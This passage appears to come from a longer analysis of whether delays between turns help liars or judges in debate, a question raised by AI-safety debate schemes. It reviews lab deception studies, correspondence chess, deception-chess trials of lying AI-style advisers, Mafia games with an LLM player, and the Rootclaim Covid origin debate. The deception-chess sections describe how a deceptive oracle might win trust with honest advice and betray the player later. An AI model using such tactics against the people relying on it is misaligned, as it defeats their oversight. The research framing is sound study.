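An experiment published in 2010 had pairs of people work on a decision task by computer, some in real time and others over several days. In half the pairs, the researchers asked one member to deceive the other.

They expected real-time communication to help the liar. Partners would feel more involved with each other and find each other more credible, so they would notice less deception. The liar would exploit this credibility, and the pair would make a worse decision.

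The results supported the first step of this prediction. Live partners were more involved, felt more connected and viewed each other more favourably than partners who worked over several days. The later steps are less certain. Deceivers presented themselves as somewhat more credible than truth-tellers did, but their partners did not find them more persuasive. Pairs that included a deceiver made poorer decisions than honest pairs.

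The published abstract doesn't report whether partners detected lies, or whether a deceiver did more damage live than over several days. The favourable ratings don't settle either question, because they cover live partners in general, including honest ones, and a person can like a liar and still disbelieve the lie. The poorer decisions don't prove that anyone was fooled, because a partner who sees through a lie still lacks the honest information that the liar should have contributed. For example, if Ines distrusted everything Felix wrote about the footbridge, she still wouldn't know about the legal limit.

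### How conversation helps a liar

The prediction came from *interpersonal deception theory*, which treats lying as something two people do together. Conversation is hard work for a liar at first, but it also builds rapport, and people tend to trust someone they feel connected to. Listeners who become suspicious usually show it, which gives the liar a chance to repair the story. Listeners may even help by filling gaps with plausible explanations of their own.

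An earlier experiment in the same line of research removed most of this help. *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?* (Burgoon, Buller and Floyd, 2001) compared dialogue with monologue, using 32 senders in each format. A sender and a partner, either friends or strangers, sat together in a laboratory furnished like a living room. The sender answered questions such as "Tell about a mistake you made recently", truthfully on two topics and deceptively on two others, by lying outright, leaving things out or being vague. The partner could ask questions and comment in the dialogue format but had to listen in silence during a monologue. Afterwards, both watched a recording and rated how clear, complete and fluent the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

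| Who rated the answers | Dialogue, truthful | Dialogue, deceptive | Monologue, truthful | Monologue, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sender | 5.14 | 4.35 | 4.75 | 3.91 |
| The partner | 5.27 | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.57 |

Senders thought they performed about 0.8 points worse when they lied, in both monologue and dialogue. Their partners noticed a decline in monologue but almost none in dialogue, so conversation seems to have hidden the difficulty that the liars felt.

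The evidence that dialogue also made lies harder to detect is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Partners rated the truthfulness of each answer from 0 to 10, senders rated their own, and Burgoon and colleagues counted the difference between the two ratings as the partner's error. Errors were largest for lies told at the start of a dialogue, but the relevant test gave p = 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also predicted that dialogue would help liars more as the conversation went on, but the results did not settle this.

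The measure may have hidden part of the effect, because liars in dialogue appear to have told milder lies. Suppose a partner rates every answer 7 for truthfulness. If the liar's own rating of an answer is 2, the partner's error is five points. If it is 4, the error is three points, although the partner trusted both answers equally.

The effect on rapport was also inconsistent. Friends reported more rapport in dialogue than in monologue (5.14 against 4.68). Strangers did too on the first topic they rated (4.41 against 4.14), but the difference had disappeared by the next topic. A judge and an advocate are more likely to be strangers than friends. Brundell's *Deception and Communication Media* (2011) found no significant effect of interactivity on lie detection.

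Even a firm result would concern feedback rather than delay, since the silent partners sat in the same room and heard every answer immediately. Delay usually removes feedback too, because someone reading an email can't interrupt the writer, but an organiser can restore it. On the New York University platform, debaters could see the judge's probabilities after each turn, so they could tell more precisely than from a frown whether the judge doubted them. A liar in a slow debate on that platform would see the judge's doubt and have days to respond to it.

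### What a liar can do with more time

Telling a lie usually takes more steps than telling the truth. In *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, Burgoon (2015) writes that a liar has to recall what really happened, choose a form of deception, invent an answer, compare it with the known facts, check that it is plausible and estimate how suspicious the listener is, while appearing normal. When the exchange is in text with delays between messages, a liar has less to control at once and is under less time pressure. Felix went through several of these steps before his Thursday email.

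Practice seems to make lies harder to tell from truths. In two experiments, Cash, Dianiska and Lane (2019, *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*) showed 241 students video clips of people truthfully or falsely describing simple actions, such as bouncing a ball, or denying having done them. The speakers had given some statements once and others three times. Students were worse at telling true descriptions from false ones when the speaker had practised, but practice made no such difference to denials.

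Practice also helped the honest speakers, because students believed practised descriptions more often whether they were true or false. Since true and false descriptions became harder to tell apart, practice probably raised belief in the lies more than belief in the truths. But the descriptions lasted only 10 to 18 seconds, and repeating one three times is very different from revising a legal or scientific argument over several days.

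Delay also makes it harder for a judge to surprise a liar. Cash and colleagues describe an earlier study in which interviewers asked for things liars had not prepared, such as a drawing of a place's layout. The responses made it possible to classify 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly. Ines's question about the closure order worked similarly on the telephone, but by email Felix had a day to prepare his answer.

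Text gives a liar some of these advantages even when replies come quickly. BYU Marriott's *Digital Deception* describes an experiment in which more than 100 students lied in about half of their answers to a chat program. They took about 10% longer to write lies than truthful answers, and they edited the lies more.

Whether editing helps a liar may depend on how motivated the liar is. Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha, in *The Motivational Enhancement Effect* (2005), paired 148 students who were strangers and had them talk face to face or by live chat, using the same personal questions as the dialogue experiment. One student in each pair lied on two of four topics. To motivate half of these liars, the researchers told them that the ability to lie predicts success in work and friendship.

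Face to face, partners rated lies as less truthful than truths only when the liar was motivated. In chat, they did so only when the liar was unmotivated, and they could not tell motivated liars' lies from their truths. Chat hides the face and body, where nervousness shows, and it lets people edit what they write, which a motivated liar has more reason to do. In a separate analysis of the language, motivated liars' chat partners also asked fewer questions. A debater who wants to rank highly probably has more in common with the motivated group.

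Woodworth and colleagues could not say whether editing, extra time or the lack of visible faces produced this result. All the liars had about five minutes to plan, and the chat was live, so the experiment shows at most the effect of a few seconds of editing. Burgoon cites two meta-analyses that give the idea less support. In one, strong motivation affected liars and truth-tellers equally, and in the other, highly motivated lies were neither easier nor harder to detect than other lies. She adds that researchers have found few reliable effects of the circumstances thought to make lying easier.

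### Judges who believe most of what they hear

Students in the chat experiment rated the honesty of their own truthful answers at 9.37 out of 10 and of their lies at 1.78. Their partners rated the same answers 7.72 and 6.86. The gap shrank from 7.6 points to less than one, and the partners placed the average lie well on the truthful side of the scale. This tendency to believe people regardless of whether they are lying is called *truth bias*.

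Truth bias can make a judge look perceptive about truths and hopeless about lies. Suppose a judge believes 80% of all statements and has no ability to tell which are true. The judge is right about 80% of truths and 20% of lies. If half of the statements are lies, accuracy is 50%. If only one in ten is a lie, it is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

Trust therefore works well among people who mostly tell the truth. It works badly in a consultancy, where half of the advocates lie.

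Real judges are slightly better than this one, averaging 54% accuracy across earlier research, according to Cash and colleagues. In the invented figures below, two judges reach that average in different ways.

| Judge | Right about truths | Right about lies | Accuracy if half are lies | Accuracy if one in ten is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ability, believes 80% of everything | 80% | 20% | 50% | 74% |
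| Slight ability, trusting | 80% | 28% | 54% | 75% |
| Slight ability, wary | 60% | 48% | 54% | 59% |

A researcher who counted only the lies would rate the wary judge far better at detection than the trusting one. Partners who worked over several days viewed each other less favourably than live partners did, so delay could well make trusting people wary.

Such a shift could also explain an odd result from bargaining. In *Deception, Detection, Demeanor, and Truth Bias in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, an allocator received money to divide with a recipient and could lie about the amount, either in person or by text chat. Recipients detected lies better in chat. When allocators seemed dishonest, recipients grew more suspicious and became worse at recognising truths, but no better at detecting lies. Recipients may have done better in chat because they could not see the allocator's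 misleading manner, but they would also have caught more lies if chat had made them warier in general.

The rating scales in the dialogue and chat experiments make it even harder to separate trust from perceptiveness. In the chat experiment, someone who rated every answer 7 would have been off by about 2.4 points on truths and 5.2 on lies, close to the real partners' errors of 2.2 and 5.3. Some researchers in the tradition of interpersonal deception theory had reported good lie detection with continuous ratings, so Levine, Shaw and Shulman (2010) tested the choice of scale directly with 140 people. They found that the apparent advantage of continuous ratings was largely illusory.

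Email's reputation for honesty doesn't justify much extra trust in it. A newer diary study of 250 people, described in the University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, again found the fewest lies per interaction in email and the most on the telephone and in video chat. But the differences between media were small, and the person communicating was a better predictor of lying than the medium.

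### Delay without losing the voice

When Ruth and Felix move from the telephone to email, Ines loses both their voices and their immediate replies. Comparing live chat with face-to-face talk helps to separate the effects of these two losses, because chat removes the voice and face but keeps the exchange more or less live. If lies were much harder to detect in live chat than face to face, some of the harm that people might blame on delay would come from writing.

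The comparisons don't agree on the direction of the effect. Woodworth and colleagues found no overall difference between the two media, with average errors of 3.62 points in chat and 3.93 face to face. Eskritt, Fraser and Bosacki (2021) had pairs discuss a social issue in the same room or by instant messaging, after asking some participants to misrepresent their opinion. Misrepresenting an opinion is closer to arguing an assigned side in a debate than telling a story about an unpleasant job is. The medium affected neither accuracy nor truth bias. Deceivers reported more anxiety than honest participants when they were in the same room as their partner, but not when they used instant messaging.

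Other research does find that missing cues matter. In a London School of Economics article, a co-author of an experiment on four media concludes that lies are harder to detect in media that carry fewer cues, and advises people on video calls to make sure the sound is on. Brundell likewise found that people judged lies better from sound alone than from sound with pictures, and typically did worse with transcripts. Written debate may therefore make lies harder for the judge to detect, but probably because the voice is missing rather than the face.

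Even live chat involves some delay. Earlier research cited by Woodworth and colleagues found that chat conversations lasted four or five times as long as similar conversations in person. They suggest two better tests: giving face-to-face liars as much preparation time as chat liars have, and showing readers a transcript of what the liar said aloud. Neither test would involve a wait of several days. The 2010 experiment did, and both of its groups communicated by computer, so it provides the most direct evidence on timing. A test using recorded voice messages sent days apart would add to this evidence, because the judge would hear the liar's voice after the liar had had time to rehearse.

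### A liar with an opponent

None of these liars had an opponent like Ruth, who knows the truth and wants to expose the lie. If a live conversation makes Ines trust people more, she trusts both Ruth and Felix more. She can't accept both of their answers, so only a difference in how much she trusts them can affect her verdict. Felix could still gain from being the better talker, but not from a general increase in her trust.

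The effects of rehearsal cancel out less fully. Both sides can prepare, but Felix has more to repair than Ruth, and Ruth has to notice what he has repaired. Researchers could test whether rapport or rehearsal matters more by spreading the turns over days. If rapport matters most, the delay should reduce a liar's success in consultancy and have much less effect in debate. If rehearsal matters most, the delay should help liars in both, unless the honest debater uses the time equally well.

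The person deceived in these experiments was both the judge and a partner in the conversation. Someone in that position has to think of replies and keep the talk going while assessing it, and interpersonal deception theory gives this burden as one reason lies succeed. In a debate the advocates do most of the talking, so Ines can listen to Felix without having to answer him. She also knows from the start that one of the two advocates is defending a false answer. The students in the dialogue experiment did not know their partner had instructions to lie, and Eskritt and colleagues deliberately gave no warning either.

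Finally, the lies were mostly about opinions and private experiences, which the listener had no way to check. A student who heard about a stranger's most unpleasant job would have gained nothing from an extra week. Nuria Sanchez points out that people outside the laboratory can question a liar again later, ask third parties and look for physical evidence. Delay could help a judge most by allowing time for these checks. If the rules allowed it, Ines could spend Wednesday telephoning the diver.

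## Chess by correspondence, chess with lying advisers, and Mafia by message

Correspondence chess players use the days between moves for this kind of checking. They need no judge because the rules of chess determine the winner. Neither player can lie about the position, since both can see the whole board. Deception chess and Mafia add lies and judgment. In deception chess, a weak player takes advice from stronger ones, some of whom secretly want that player to lose. In Mafia, a group votes on which of its members are lying.

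### Fifty days for ten moves

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) organises the world championship in correspondence chess. Under ICCF's rules for standard online games (ICCF, 2026), each player has 50 days for every ten moves and carries forward any time saved. A reply within 24 hours uses no time. After 20 days on a single move, each further day counts double, so a player who thinks for 23 days uses 26 days of the allowance. Players can take up to 45 days of leave a year.

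Before choosing a move, players may consult chess engines (programs that analyse positions), books and databases of past games. They may not ask another person, except a teammate or captain in a team event.

Correspondence chess players need to remember very little between moves, because the position on the board contains almost everything that matters for the next move and they can keep notes of the variations they have already analysed. However, a substitute who takes over a game in a team event won't know the plan behind the earlier moves unless someone hands over the notes. In games by post, players must also repeat the opponent's last move on the card with their reply, and they lose five days if they make a mistake. Felix, by contrast, did not have to restate Ruth's point before he answered it.

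Losing players have a reason to stall. Correspondence players call very slow play in a hopeless position the "Dead Man's Defense". ICCF warns players who do it and disciplines them if they continue.

### Why top players nearly always draw

Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reported that players in the newest championship final had finished 54% of their games by August 2026, all of them draws. The previous final lasted from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counted 126 draws and ten wins in it, and all ten wins came about because one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died suddenly. The ten opponents who gained these wins shared the title. The totals imply that six other players had already drawn with Dronov, so they apparently missed a share of the title only because their games with him ended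 before he died.

These finals are extreme but not unusual. Glickman (2025) reports in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* that about 95% of games between top-rated correspondence players end in a draw, while weaker players draw far less often. In *Not all draws are the same*, the correspondence grandmaster Nickel (2025) puts the figure at around 98% in many tournaments. So many draws make it hard to tell who is the better player. ICCF has adopted a rating system that Glickman designed for this problem, and Nickel has organised a tournament to test a tie-break that scores some draws higher than others.

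Glickman and Nickel both attribute the draws mainly to engines. Long thinking time alone is unlikely to explain them, because players already had days for each move when they played by postcard, and draws have become much more common since then.

Players without engines benefit from more time, at least up to a few minutes a move. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared the same 20 grandmasters in slow and very fast games at a Dutch tournament in 1998 and 1999. They used a chess program to measure, in pawns, how much worse each move was than the best one available.

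| | About 3 minutes a move | About 7.5 seconds a move |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves worse than the program's choice | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of these errors | 0.98 pawns | 1.45 pawns |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.20 pawns | 0.38 pawns |

The grandmasters roughly halved their average loss when they had 24 times as long to think, and all but two did better in the slow games. Each player faced the same opponents at both speeds, so differences in skill can't explain the result.

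The effect of time is harder to measure within a single game. *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports that players are less likely to find the best move when they spend longer on a move. Players probably think longest about the hardest positions, so this doesn't mean that thinking hurts them. The slow debates at New York University pose the same problem, because judges put off confusing debates.

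*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) avoids the problem by holding the position fixed. The researchers trained a program to imitate human players and tested it on 183,426 positions in which real players had been short of time. It blundered about as often as the people had. When the researchers gave it plenty of time on the clock in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. In three-minute games between amateurs, however, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that a small increase in the number of possible blunders affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in the time available. Extra time also helped relatively less in the more dangerous positions.

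These experiments allow at most a few minutes a move, while correspondence players have days and engines. To separate the effect of time from that of engines, researchers would need to have similar players play at both speeds, with and without an engine. Until then, the draw rates mostly show what happens when both sides have a tool that finds nearly every mistake. If Ruth and Felix each had such a tool for arguments, Felix should lose rather than draw, because he starts with the false answer. This assumes that Ines can understand the mistakes Ruth's tool finds.

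### Advice from someone who wants you to lose

Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed using chess to study advice from an AI that people cannot trust. A player would get advice from an "oracle", a much stronger chess program, without knowing whether it was designed to help the player win or lose. Deceptive oracles would be common enough that a player who always followed the advice would do worse than one who ignored it. The researchers would test when the player could still benefit from the advice. In one variant, a friendly and a deceptive oracle debate in front of the player.

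A deceptive oracle has to steer the game towards positions where a bad move looks good, and the player must not see the problem until several moves later. If it suggested terrible moves, the player would stop listening. It can suggest good moves to gain trust, but too many of them may leave the player in a position they can win without further help. The friendly oracle has a problem too, because the best move sometimes looks strange to a weaker player.

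In 2023 members of LessWrong, an online forum, tried the idea with human advisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about advanced AI, had suggested such an experiment on Facebook to indicate whether people could have AI systems do their "alignment homework", the research needed to make AI safe, if they couldn't trust the answers.

*Deception Chess* describes the first game. Alex, the player, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the three advisers about 1500 to 1600. Zane, the organiser, was the honest adviser, and Adam and Aphyer were the liars. Zane put the opponent, a program called Komodo 12, at 1200 to 1300. Everyone talked in one text chat, in a single sitting that took about two and a half of the three hours allowed.

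Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70% probability that Aphyer was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to be "almost entirely honest", gain Alex's trust and betray it later, but Alex's opponent played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. A liar with this plan needs more turns, and longer waits between the same number of turns would not have helped.

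One of Aphyer's lies saved Alex from a serious mistake. On move 21, Zane recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he invented a danger that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and played something quieter. An engine later showed that the danger was real. With more time, Aphyer might have discovered this and kept quiet, leaving all three advisers in favour of the queen move, and Alex treated unanimous advice as a strong sign that a move was good. But Zane might have used the same time to find the danger and warn Alex.

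Honest advice also went unused. On move 30, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, and the others found the suggestion too suspicious. Zane later wondered whether an honest adviser should avoid good moves that look bad, but thought doing so would be risky.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggestions than to think of good moves alone. But Alex did notice who had suggested the moves that turned out badly, such as one of Adam's on move 17. Most debate judges don't get this kind of feedback, because they don't learn during a debate which claims were true.

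In the second game, by contrast, the player lost. Max was new to chess and had three advisers rated around 1900, two of them liars. The opponent was Komodo 10, officially rated 1400. Max mixed up move notation and rushed many decisions for fear of running out of time. On move 22 Blake, one of the liars, recommended capturing a rook, which Conor, the honest adviser, called a horrible blunder. Max took the rook at once and soon lost. Yet Max said afterwards that Blake was clearly lying, and also identified the second liar after learning there were two.

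Alex won after trusting a liar, and Max lost despite identifying one. Recognising liars is evidently a different skill from making good decisions, and a researcher who recorded only the results would miss this.

### Why two games prove little

The organiser completed only two games. One win in two is compatible with almost any underlying success rate, from about 1% to 99% by the usual statistical standard. Alex might also have won without advisers. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points below the opponent scores about 9% on average without help, counting a draw as half a win. Nobody played comparison games without advisers.

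The two games can't show the effect of time either, since both had a three-hour limit. They also differed in the players' skill, the gap between player and advisers, and the opponent. Max played hastily, so more time might have helped, but Max also lacked the knowledge to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

With a day for each move, Max could have set up the position on another board and asked Blake what the opponent would do after the capture. Max could also have told Blake and Conor to play out the game from there against each other to see who won. Testing advice this way would probably expose most bad advice, but it would also make chess a poor model for the problem that interested Yudkowsky, because nobody can safely test a dangerous AI system's plan before carrying it out in the real world.

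The lying advisers could also have used the day to look for moves that seem good and turn out badly only a few moves later, as Miller and colleagues expected a deceptive oracle to do. If the advisers could also use engines, the honest one would probably gain more, because an ordinary engine looks for good moves rather than bad moves that look good.

### A jury that includes the liars

Dmitry Davidoff invented Mafia in the 1980s as a game for people in one room. Each player secretly receives a role. A minority are Mafia, who know one another, and the rest are townsfolk, who know only their own role. During each "day" everyone discusses who might be Mafia and votes to remove one player. During the "night" the Mafia secretly choose a townsperson to remove. The town wins by voting out all the Mafia, and the Mafia win by outnumbering or eliminating the town.

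The group therefore acts as the judge, but it includes the deceivers, who argue and vote like everyone else. The townsfolk also know less than the honest debater in a debate. Ruth knows why the bridge closed, whereas an innocent player knows only that they themselves are innocent. After each vote, however, the group learns the removed player's role and can reread the earlier discussion with that in mind.

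On Mafiascum, a forum that started in 2002, a game day usually lasts two weeks. De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018) used the forum as a source of labelled lies for *The Mafiascum Dataset*. They collected 685 usable games and combined each player's messages from a game into one document, which produced 9,676 documents averaging 3,940 words.

The forum expects players to post at least every 48 hours, and a player who has to drop out gets a replacement. There is about one replacement for every three places in a game. The replacement has to read the whole game before continuing, and often begins by commenting on all of it. A townsperson's replacement can read everything the earlier player posted, but can't learn the suspicions that player kept private.

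In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) studied much faster Mafia games, in which each game day lasted about two minutes and a whole game about fifteen. They call the games "asynchronous" because players have no fixed turns and can write whenever they like. But everyone is present in one live chat, so the games are synchronous in the sense used here. The 21 games had 7 to 12 players each, one of them an AI, and produced 2,558 messages.

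The AI player was a program that prompted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two steps. The first prompt told the model to choose between speaking and waiting, and favored speaking if the AI had sent less than its share of the messages. If the model chose to speak, a second prompt generated the message, which the program delayed by about one second per word to imitate typing. The AI sent an average of 4.28 messages a day, and the human players sent 4.54.

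### Silence and long posts

Mafia players on the forum posted less often than townsfolk but wrote longer posts, so their daily word counts were about the same. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that deceivers may wait to see a sincere opinion before posting, or may fear drawing attention. Townsfolk can post a thought as soon as they have it, because they know it is genuine. But the differences are small. If someone compared one Mafia player with one townsperson and always picked the one with longer posts as the deceiver, they would be right about 55% of the time.

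De Ruiter and Kachergis also describe two earlier studies of deception at different speeds.

| Setting | Pace | How deceivers wrote, compared with honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Mafia games in chat rooms | 3 minutes to agree on a vote | Fewer words |
| American students persuading a partner by email | Several days | More words |
| Mafiascum forum | About two weeks for each game day | Longer but less frequent posts |

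The pattern suggests that deceivers say less when they must answer at once and more when they can prepare. That would fit the idea that rehearsal helps liars, but the studies also differ in language, task and motivation. The participants in the email study were students completing compulsory assignments, and the liars may have written more because their assignment was more interesting.

In Eckhaus and colleagues' fast games, the group was especially likely to vote out the player who had talked most that day. Talking a lot may look suspicious, or players already under suspicion may talk more to defend themselves. If deceivers in these games were quieter than other players, as they were in the Chinese games, voters often suspected the wrong people.

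A debater cannot hide by staying silent, because the judge expects a speech from each side. A pause reveals less about a Mafia player on a forum, where players have 48 hours to post, than in a two-minute chat. The same is true of debaters who have longer to reply.

Neither Mafia study shows whether slow play helps the deceivers win. De Ruiter and Kachergis do not report how often the Mafia won. Eckhaus and colleagues plot win percentages by role and conclude that the AI won about as often as human players, both as Mafia and as a townsperson. Exact figures for both studies would still be hard to compare, because only the forum games include players with special powers.

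When asked after each game which player was the AI, 59.6% of the human players answered correctly. Eckhaus and colleagues present this as a sign that people struggled to identify it, but someone guessing at random among the other players would be right only about 15% of the time.

### How much a permanent record gives away

De Ruiter and Kachergis trained a simple program to recognise Mafia players from their writing. Given one Mafia player and one townsperson, it would rate the Mafia player as more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure varied with the amount of text.

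| Words a player had written | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| 50 to 999 | 55% |
| 1,000 to 2,999 | 59% |
| 5,000 to 8,999 | 68% |
| 9,000 to 10,999 | 59% |
| 11,000 or more | 62% |

A longer record helped up to a point. The drop after 9,000 words may be due to chance, because that group has only 310 documents. Players who write a lot may also differ from others in ways unrelated to lying.

In the chat games, a program separated Mafia messages from innocent ones far better, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But only the Mafia can write at night, when they discuss whom to remove, and the townsfolk never see those messages. A program that recognised night-time conversation would identify many Mafia messages without detecting any lies, so the higher score doesn't show that fast liars are easier to catch.

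The forum program measured only style, such as sentence length and word choice. It did not check whether a player's story on the tenth day matched the one from the second, as Ines did when she compared Felix's emails. A permanent record could therefore help human players more than it helped the program, which scored 59%, though de Ruiter and Kachergis did not measure how well the players detected lies.

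Experienced deceivers also know that other players will look back at what they did. Once the group exposes a Mafia member, an obvious check is who had voted to protect that player. But de Ruiter and Kachergis cite a forum member's analysis of games for new players, in which Mafia members were just as likely as townsfolk to join the vote that removed another Mafia member.

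## The Rootclaim debate on the origin of Covid-19

Saar Wilf and Peter Miller debated, for $100,000 a side, whether the virus behind Covid-19 passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Unlike in a game of Mafia, where the players learn at the end who was lying, the true answer has not been revealed. The two sides exchanged slides and written answers before each of three live video sessions. Miller, who argued for a natural origin, won. Wilf thought Miller's skill as a debater had counted for too much, and wanted to hold future debates in text.

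Both men argued for what they believed, so neither was trying to deceive the judges. The debate is relevant to another concern about live formats, that the better performer may win even when his opponent has the better case.

### Three sessions and a hundred hours

Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, runs Rootclaim, a project that applies Bayesian analysis to disputed questions. Its analysts start with the odds between two explanations and multiply them by a factor for each piece of evidence. They judged a laboratory origin more likely, and Wilf offers to bet $100,000 on any of their conclusions. Miller, a programmer who had never debated before, took the bet. The blogger Scott Alexander, who held the stakes and watched the sessions, gives the fullest account in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*.

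According to *Did CoViD-19 come from a lab?*, an online article about the wager, each judge could choose natural origin, laboratory origin or undecided, and a side won only if both judges chose it. The judges Wilf and Miller agreed on were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology.

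| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ten days before each session | The sides shared their slides |
| By two days before | The sides replied in writing to the judges' questions and to each other |
| At the session | Opening arguments, then three hours of questions from the judges and the other side |
| Outside the sessions | The judges checked claims and wrote their decisions |

The sessions covered, in order, the earliest known cases, the virus's genetics and the weighing of the evidence. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place in the genetics session.

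Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, only about 15 of which were spent watching and moderating the sessions. Both judges chose natural origin, Van Treuren in a 10,000-word decision and Stansifer in a 30,000-word one.

### Memory, quickness and homework

A speaker in a live debate can't use a study they don't remember, and the judge may mistake their weak answer for a weak case. In text, the speaker could look the study up and reply the next day. Wilf's complaint was therefore reasonable, and Alexander supports part of it by describing Miller as having an almost photographic memory for research papers and a detailed mental map of the market where the first confirmed patient worked.

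But he also says that Miller had a ten-slide presentation ready for each challenge. Ten slides can't be made on the spot, so Miller had foreseen the objections and prepared answers, which he could have pasted into an email just as easily. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller knew much more about the subject and had "invested much more time". A text debate would have let Wilf look up what he had forgotten, but not make up for the years Miller had spent on the question, unless the gaps between turns were very long.

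The live format was a risk for Miller too. He wrote to Alexander that his biggest fear was that he would choke, or lie awake the night before, and that he wasn't much worried about being wrong on the science.

Wilf wanted the debate to use text instead of video and the judges to report their thinking more often. Alexander found both changes reasonable but didn't think they would have altered the outcome. He thought Miller's evidence held up under questioning and Wilf's didn't. His opinion deserves some weight, but the debaters' performance may have influenced him too, since his confidence in a natural origin rose from about 50% to 90% while he watched.

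The reactions of other viewers are hard to interpret. On Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, Rootclaim's chance of winning started at about 70% and fell as the recordings came out. In a separate market on the origin of Covid-19, the probability of a laboratory origin fell much less, from about 70% to 60%. Perhaps bettors thought Miller was the better debater without thinking he was right. Alexander also suggests that most people in the second market never watched the debate.

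That market, Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?*, fell 13 percentage points when the debate was released and another 12 when Alexander's article was published. The article's readers saw Miller's arguments in text, without his voice or speed, but they also read the verdict and Alexander's own conclusion. The second drop is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments persuaded people without Miller's delivery.

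### Which points depended on the live sessions

Much of what the two sides disputed was already in documents that anyone could read.

| Disputed point | Available in writing beforehand | What happened live |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 92 patients had Covid-19 before the first confirmed case | A World Health Organization report that reviewed and rejected all 92 | Wilf raised the cases and Miller cited the rejection |
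| What the Wuhan laboratory had planned | A 2018 grant proposal | The sides read unclear passages differently |
| Whether the laboratory could have grown the virus without leaving signs of it | Less, since Deigin called Miller's argument speculative original research | Deigin doubted the argument but did not refute it |
| How large the probabilities should be | Rootclaim's online analysis | Wilf mentioned much larger figures and Miller mocked them |

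The 92 cases give Wilf's complaint little support. His team could have read the report before the session, and the judges could read it afterwards. Miller's memory may have helped him answer faster, but a slower debater with the same document could have given that answer a day later. This also applies to the grant proposal, since its wording was the same for everyone.

More time would have helped most with the argument about growing the virus. An opponent can prepare for a published study without knowing exactly how the other side will use it, but new research by the other debater is harder to answer because nobody else has checked it. If the slides set out the argument in full, ten days with them might be enough to find a flaw, but not to consult several specialists or repeat the work.

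The dispute over probabilities is the clearest case of live discussion making things worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* reconstructs it. During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to one for a laboratory origin to illustrate where the evidence would lead if human error were ignored. Rootclaim's website gave far more cautious figures. Miller responded to the spoken figure with a slide showing even more extreme odds for the other side, as a joke at Rootclaim's expense. Some people later criticized him as if the slide were his real estimate. The misunderstanding would probably not have arisen if the two sides had argued only about figures they had filed in advance.

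### What the judges wrote

Wilf's request for more feedback came from a complaint about how the judges had used the numbers. Rootclaim had deliberately kept its factors small, in case its reasoning was wrong. Wilf said he could have put the chance of one genetic feature arising naturally at one in a million, but he used a factor of only 20. Miller put the chance that a laboratory leak would first show up at the market at one in 10,000. Treat each figure as the full strength of that piece of evidence, and the two together favour a natural origin by

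10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 to 1.

With Wilf's uncautious figure they favour a laboratory by

1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 to 1.

A judge who took both sides' numbers at face value would therefore have penalised Wilf for being careful. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) argued that this had happened. He wrote that where the judges could not decide between the sides, "their result was some average of the two".

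The judges' totals don't look like an even average of the two sides. In Alexander's table of everyone's estimates, Wilf's factors multiplied to about 500 to 1 for a laboratory origin, and Miller's to roughly 10²¹ to 1 against. The geometric mean of the two is about a billion to 1 against. Stansifer's total was about 1,300 to 1 against and van Treuren's about 300 to 1 against, both much nearer to Wilf's figure than to Miller's. The judges could still have averaged the sides on a few important factors, so this doesn't fully answer the complaint.

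Stansifer put his calculation after a long discussion of the evidence, and wrote that he was "not convinced that this Bayesian calculation is even an appropriate way" to compare the explanations. He included it because that seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren worked through the question both intuitively and with numbers, and was relieved when the results agreed. He admitted to being unskilled at the method and wrote, "I am sure I made significant mistakes." Wilf was probably right that the judges' arithmetic had flaws, but it is not clear that correcting them would have reversed decisions the judges had also reached without the arithmetic.

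These passages can't show whether Miller's fluency influenced the judges, because people who find a confident speaker convincing usually think the argument convinced them. The judges had some protection, since each spent about 85 hours away from the debaters and used part of that time to check claims. Audiences at ordinary public debates don't check claims this way, and Science-Based Medicine is objecting to debates of that kind. The website has long argued, with some exceptions, against debating people who deny established science.

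More feedback from the judges might have helped Wilf. They already sent written questions and asked more in the sessions, and the last session was about how to weigh evidence, which is where he thought they went wrong. But he could learn only part of their thinking from their questions, and he hadn't realised that they would do Bayesian calculations of their own. He would have known if each judge had sent a short note before the last session saying how they meant to use the numbers. He would have learned less about their method from a running probability, of the kind the New York University team asked for, and provisional judgments can strengthen order effects.

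Wilf got to comment on the judges' reasoning only after they had decided. He asked them to correct what he considered mistakes in their written statements, which delayed publication of the verdict.

### A mistake about mice

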